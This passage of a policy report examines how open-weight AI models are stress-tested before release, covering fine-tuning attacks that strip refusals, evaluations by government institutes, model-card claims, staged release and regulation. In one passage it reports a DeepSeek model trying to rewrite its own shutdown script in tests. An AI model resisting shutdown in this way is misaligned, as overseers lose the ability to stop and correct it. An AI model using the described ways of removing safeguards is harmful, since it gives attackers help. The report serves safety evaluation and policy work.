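Some readers replied to his post that the scores exaggerated the danger. One thought OpenAI had tuned the model to do well on benchmarks and that the model made things up too often to help an attacker much. Another, with laboratory experience, said that written tests don't measure physical skills such as handling a pipette without contaminating a sample. If so, a high score on any of the four tests is poor evidence that a novice could do the work.

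Others compared OpenAI with its competitors. Mowshowitz quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who praised the company for fine-tuning the model and disclosing which advice it had rejected. Adler also complained that OpenAI had broken, and then quietly dropped, an earlier promise to test all its frontier models equally rigorously. David Manheim, another critic of open releases, thought OpenAI had acted about as responsibly as possible, which he called "a very low bar".

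### Tests of later open-weight models

At least one leading open-weight developer, Z.ai, now supports this kind of testing in writing. In a framework that Z.ai helped produce, Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing after adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. They also want developers to test changes to the weights that OpenAI's study did not cover, including editing, compression and merging with other models. The framework appeared in November 2026, after the releases of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and it makes recommendations for developers without reporting results from tests of Z.ai's own models.

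Government evaluators have tested several recent open-weight models, mostly to compare their capabilities with those of closed models. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking only modestly better than an earlier DeepSeek model at hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a similar comparison from spring 2026. These results help assess added risk, but a general lag of eight months doesn't show what an attacker could train the model to do.

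In July 2026, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) before Moonshot released the weights, when a test could still influence the release. According to TechInformed, the model completed a simulated network attack, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations. The institutes switched off the separate safeguards on the American models they used for comparison so that these didn't distort the result. But they could run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, and they based their overall estimate of its capability on a single benchmark.

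UK AISI didn't tune the open models when it compared open and closed models on hacking, so it may have slightly underestimated them, The Decoder reports. AISI has studied fine-tuning directly in specialised biology models. Its *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason for releasing weights, but AISI's tests found that filtering doesn't necessarily survive fine-tuning.

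SecureBio, which helped to test gpt-oss, now has access to versions of OpenAI's closed models that lack safeguards. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared several configurations of the same model, including one with no biological safeguards. With only the separate filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of biological orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. With an open-weight model, OpenAI would have had to find that problem before publishing the weights. Unlike the gpt-oss study, SecureBio's assessment did not involve training the model to be more dangerous.

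Repeating OpenAI's experiment on a leading open model of 2026, such as Kimi K3, would take far more computing power. The compressed weights of gpt-oss-120b fit on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b, so few outside teams could afford to fine-tune it repeatedly. Its developer already has the hardware and training software, and can run the test before anyone else has a copy of the model.

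## What a developer can claim when it releases a model

A fine-tuning test may take weeks, but most people will learn the result from a sentence or two in the model card, the developer's description of the model for its users. A summary that short easily omits the conditions the result depends on: which version the testers attacked, how hard they tried, and what they would have counted as failure.

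### Wording the claim

Suppose a developer has finished testing version 1.0 of a new open-weight model. The table lists five claims the developer might want to make and, for each, the claim its test results would support instead. The results are invented for this example.

| Overreaching claim | Claim the results would support |
|---|---|
| The model refuses harmful requests. | In November 2026, version 1.0 refused 980 of 1,000 harmful requests, and 870 when the red team added published jailbreaks. The target was 850. LoRA fine-tuning that cost $40 removed nearly all refusals. |
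| The model stays safe when customers adapt it. | In November 2026, the red team fine-tuned version 1.0 on three harmless datasets, five times each, for up to $500 a run. The worst copy refused 610 of the 1,000 requests, below the target of 850, so customers should retest their copies. |
| The model knows nothing about biological weapons. | In November 2026, a helpful-only copy of version 1.0 scored 31% on a biology exam. Guessing gives 25%, and the level of concern is 60%. The red team spent $1,000 on trying different prompts and gave the model no documents or search tools. |
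| The model is tamper-proof. | By 30 November 2026, 60 fine-tuning runs of five kinds had raised version 1.0 to at most 48% on the same exam, below the 60% level. The runs used public text and cost $20,000 in total. |
| The release adds no risk. | In November 2026, the red team spent $2,000 on each of four models to remove refusals. Version 1.0 then completed 41% of a set of hacking tasks, and the best of three named open-weight rivals completed 43%. The team had decided beforehand to count a lead of more than five points as added risk. |

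The supported claims are longer, but they give another team enough information to repeat the test or identify an attack it left out. They also limit what a reader can infer. For example, the $20,000 in the fourth claim is the cost of the whole search. A single run cost about $333 on average, so the developer can't claim that an attack would cost at least $20,000.

Thinking Machines, an American company, released the weights of its Inkling model in July 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* concludes that the release was "not likely to add material risk" beyond that of existing open-weight models. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that Inkling "did not present risk of material uplift" beyond what was already available. The first wording is better because it allows for some uncertainty, but neither document defines "material".

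The company had fine-tuned copies of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and run them on its biology, chemistry and hacking tests, where they did about as well as existing open-weight models. This is good practice, and it supports a claim about what Inkling can do once its refusals are gone. It is weaker evidence about what a well-funded attacker could teach the model, because the company describes only training to comply, even though it calls this a study of worst-case capabilities. OpenAI, by contrast, also trained gpt-oss to get better at biology and hacking.

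### What a model card should disclose

To judge a claim of tamper resistance, a reader has to know how strong the attacks were and what result would have counted against the developer. AISI has published an example checklist for the overall safety strategy of an open-weight release. The table below checks three models against a narrower list of questions that covers only fine-tuning tests. The gpt-oss column draws on OpenAI's model card and paper. The last column draws on the Inkling card, the company's post and Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), which describes the safety tests in almost the same words as the Inkling card.

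| What the reader needs | gpt-oss | Inkling and Inkling-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Version attacked | A near-final version | Copies of both models; exact starting version unclear |
| Assumed attacker and budget | Skilled team with a seven-figure computing budget | No information |
| Kinds of attack | Training to remove refusals and to add skill in biology and hacking | Fine-tuning to remove refusals |
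| Number of runs | One biology run | No information |
| Scores after the attack | Yes, with error bars | No figures |
| General ability after the attack | Unchanged on a science exam once refusals were gone | No information |
| Threshold | OpenAI's "High" level, without public pass marks | "Material" uplift, without a definition |
| Models used for comparison | Named | "Existing open-weight models", without names |
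| Outside scrutiny | Three reviewers of the method | Four organisations that tested the models |

OpenAI disclosed far more than appears in the two Inkling cards. The cards give scores for how the released models handle harmful requests, such as 98.6% for Inkling on StrongREJECT, but no scores for the copies without refusals. For an open-weight model, the missing scores matter most. In *Inkling* (2026), Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, remarks that the Inkling card is much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories.

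The Inkling cards are more useful to an ordinary customer. They disclose that the models sometimes comply with harmful requests framed as role-play or worded indirectly, and they recommend adding moderation software.

Developers so rarely report testing fine-tuned copies of their models that even a brief mention is progress. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. Six reports mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety. Only the gpt-oss report described tests in which someone tampered with the model, and none described a staged release or training meant to resist tampering. Developers may have done some of this work without reporting it, but readers can't credit them for tests they haven't described.

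### Why claims age

People conclude from a statement like "In November 2026, 60 runs failed to reach 60%" that the model is hard to make dangerous. That conclusion can become false without any change to the weights, even though the statement itself will always be true.

The simplest reason is that training gets cheaper. If the cost of an attack halves every h years, an attack that costs C today will cost

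C × (1/2)<sup>t/h</sup>

after t years. With a halving time of one year, a $10,000 attack would cost $1,250 after three years. The real decline can be much faster, as the estimates in *Badllama 3* suggest. The cost can also fall to almost nothing overnight, when somebody posts a modified copy and everyone else only has to download it. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, makes a similar point about prompts in *Security Stress Test*, its study of DeepSeek V4-Pro. Once someone shares a way around an open-weight model's safeguards, people can go on using it indefinitely, because the developer can't patch the copies.

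Skill is also becoming less of an obstacle. The forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that an attacker can have a capable AI agent do much of the engineering, so a safeguard does little more than raise the attacker's costs. A claim that only a skilled developer could break a safeguard may therefore become outdated sooner than a claim about how many dollars the attack would cost. Red teams should at least use the best coding agents that their assumed attacker could rent.

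Claims about missing knowledge have other weaknesses. A filter that works partly because good documents are scarce will protect less once someone publishes a good collection. Search tools can also supply the missing facts without training, and they keep improving. Some protection may remain even then, because human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may hold for language models. They knew of no direct test on large ones.

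Better training methods can also make an old base model more capable. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026 and compared the model's hacking ability to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which has the same base model. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* reports that GLM-5.3 did about 50% better than GLM-5.2 on Z.ai's own coding benchmark and that its hacking ability had grown unexpectedly fast. CAISI's finding was therefore out of date within six weeks as a guide to what the base model could become.

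A developer can't stop this, but it can put a review date on each claim and say what would trigger an earlier review, such as a cheaper public attack or a new collection of specialist data. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend retesting before release whenever the training data, post-training, tools or release plan changes. After release, the developer can't recall the model, but it can still withdraw a claim and warn the people who rely on it.

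### Staged release

Nobody can take back published weights, so the developer's best chance to act on a bad surprise is before it publishes them. In a staged release, it gives a few people access to the model, then more people, and watches what happens at each stage.

Under Thinking Machines' plan, defenders first get early access to look for weaknesses and fix them. Vetted groups may then fine-tune the model or study its internals, and the public gets a monitored service before anyone can download the weights. The company says the sequence need not end in open weights. It also admits that it hasn't decided what evidence would justify moving a model from one stage to the next, so the plan is not yet a release standard.

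Hosted fine-tuning is a useful intermediate stage before a developer releases a model's weights. Users can change the model almost as freely as if they had the weights, but the provider can see what they do and revoke their access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial interest in recommending one. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using this stage to rehearse an open release wouldn't usually restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. But someone planning serious harm could wait for the weights, so a trial period with little serious misuse is only weak evidence that an open release will be safe.

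When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. It then published the weights under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

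eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. The volunteers who maintain many such projects could hardly fix all of those in two weeks, and users would then have to install the fixes. Still, even a brief gap gives outsiders a chance to test the model. UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 in the eleven days that Moonshot had planned between launching it as a hosted service and releasing the weights.

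Approval for hosted release shouldn't automatically qualify a model for open-weight release. A policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026 requires separate approvals for its online service and for open weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The separation matters because, in a Concordia AI test the week before, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% without them. DeepSeek will now test models intended for open release without such filters. This is a clear improvement, but it doesn't test the effects of fine-tuning, because the model's refusal training is still in place.

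Some proposals stop short of a public download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety, and CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe* suggests that some models' weights might in future go only to verified users. This would keep many of the benefits for research, but the weights could leak from any verified user's computer, and one leak would make them public.

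Casper and colleagues discuss technical ways to restrict access to a model's weights, such as keeping some of its layers on the developer's server. Passing data back and forth would cause delays for users, and attackers might reconstruct the missing layers. Running a model in encrypted form is practical only for models with up to tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than leading open-weight models have.

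### Marginal risk as a release standard

Most arguments for releasing a particular model rest on marginal risk, which is the risk it adds compared with existing models and other technologies. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness this way.

The case for the standard is strong when good substitutes exist. If ten equally capable models are already available to download, withholding an eleventh stops almost no attackers but deprives everyone else of the model. A developer held responsible for everything its model could do, including what a search engine already makes easy, could hardly release anything useful.

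Some groups would lose a lot if developers stopped releasing open weights. Tse and colleagues' list includes communities whose languages commercial developers neglect and security teams that want to run a model on their own machines. Open weights also spread influence over AI beyond a few rich companies and directly benefit safety research. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is, and how to remove it along a single direction, only because they could study open weights.

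Even some developers of closed models accept much of this. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" and that his company has never advocated a ban. Hedlin (2026) goes further in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, calling for the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, since most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which models are dangerous, and marginal risk doesn't determine which ones are.

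Thinking Machines compared Inkling with open-weight models already in circulation. Such a comparison is reassuring only to the extent that those models are safe, and most of their developers have published no tests of what an attacker could turn them into. The claim that a new model is no worse than existing ones can therefore be true even if nobody knows how dangerous the existing ones are.

Comparing capabilities can also miss a change in who can use them. Inkling-Small scores slightly higher than Inkling on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software (80.2% against 77.6%). In compressed form, Inkling needs at least four of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, while Inkling-Small runs on one. The smaller model is hardly an advance in scores, but many more people can afford to run it. Thinking Machines says it also considered whether its models made harmful capability easier to use.

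The most serious objection is that small steps add up, the "boiling frog" problem described earlier. DeepSeek's new policy shows how this could happen. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek applies separately to each area of risk:

- **Below the strongest open-weight model:** DeepSeek can release the weights.
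- **Level with that model or above it:** the release needs extra analysis, safeguards and approval.
- **At the global frontier:** DeepSeek must also document a sufficient safety margin below its "red lines", the outcomes it considers unacceptable.

Suppose a DeepSeek model scores 50 on a hacking test and the strongest open-weight model scores 48. The DeepSeek model falls in the middle tier. If a careless rival then releases a model that scores 55, DeepSeek's model drops to the lowest tier, although it hasn't changed. This is correct on a strict view of marginal risk, because attackers now have something better. But if every company followed the same rule, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

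The red lines partly correct for this, because they don't move when a rival releases something. Reporting two comparisons would also help. If the best open-weight model scored 20 in 2023 and 48 today, a new model that scores 50 adds two points of risk over today's best model and 30 over the 2023 baseline. The developer can use the first number to judge whether withholding the model would achieve much, while governments and people who defend computer systems can use the second to see how much the situation has changed. Tse and colleagues likewise ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change their threshold for release.

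### Laws, codes and frameworks

The European Union's AI Act legally requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them, test them adversarially, report serious incidents and keep them secure. These requirements apply even if the provider publishes the model's weights.

Signing the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance in some other way. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. They also promise independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only one. They can provide this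 through an API, on their own premises or by making the weights public. A public download doesn't by itself give evaluators a helpful-only version, though they can usually make one from the weights. The access duty doesn't apply to models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, one already judged acceptable, so the Code also allows for marginal comparison.

Under the EU rules, someone who modifies a model can become its legal provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That may deter a company that retrains an open model and sells the result, but it will do little to deter an anonymous uploader. Tse and colleagues say it is still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes after release.

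American guidance is voluntary. In its January 2025 draft on managing misuse risk, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises developers to estimate how much a model could help malicious actors before they deploy it, and to consider what those actors could already do without it. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to adopt a framework for reviewing models before release, but participation is also voluntary.

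The 2026 Singapore Consensus is not binding. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call it a scientific consensus on research priorities and "not a policy document". Its priorities for open-weight models include testing for the worst misuse before release, in part by deliberately retraining the models for harm. They also include tools for tracing harmful models and preparing society for misuse that isn't prevented.

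The November 2026 framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai is the most specific about release decisions, though it is only guidance. It sorts models into three zones. A green-zone model can have a full open release, but only if the risk stays broadly acceptable for the modified versions people are likely to make, including ones with refusals removed. A yellow-zone model gets a restricted or staged release, and a red-zone model isn't released until its developer has re-evaluated it.

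Tse and colleagues also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because the developer loses its other controls. They don't say how much lower. They recommend an overall judgement that weighs the model's abilities, the likely attackers, the setting and how well society could cope, and they note that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. Two developers could therefore follow the framework in good faith and put the same model in different zones.
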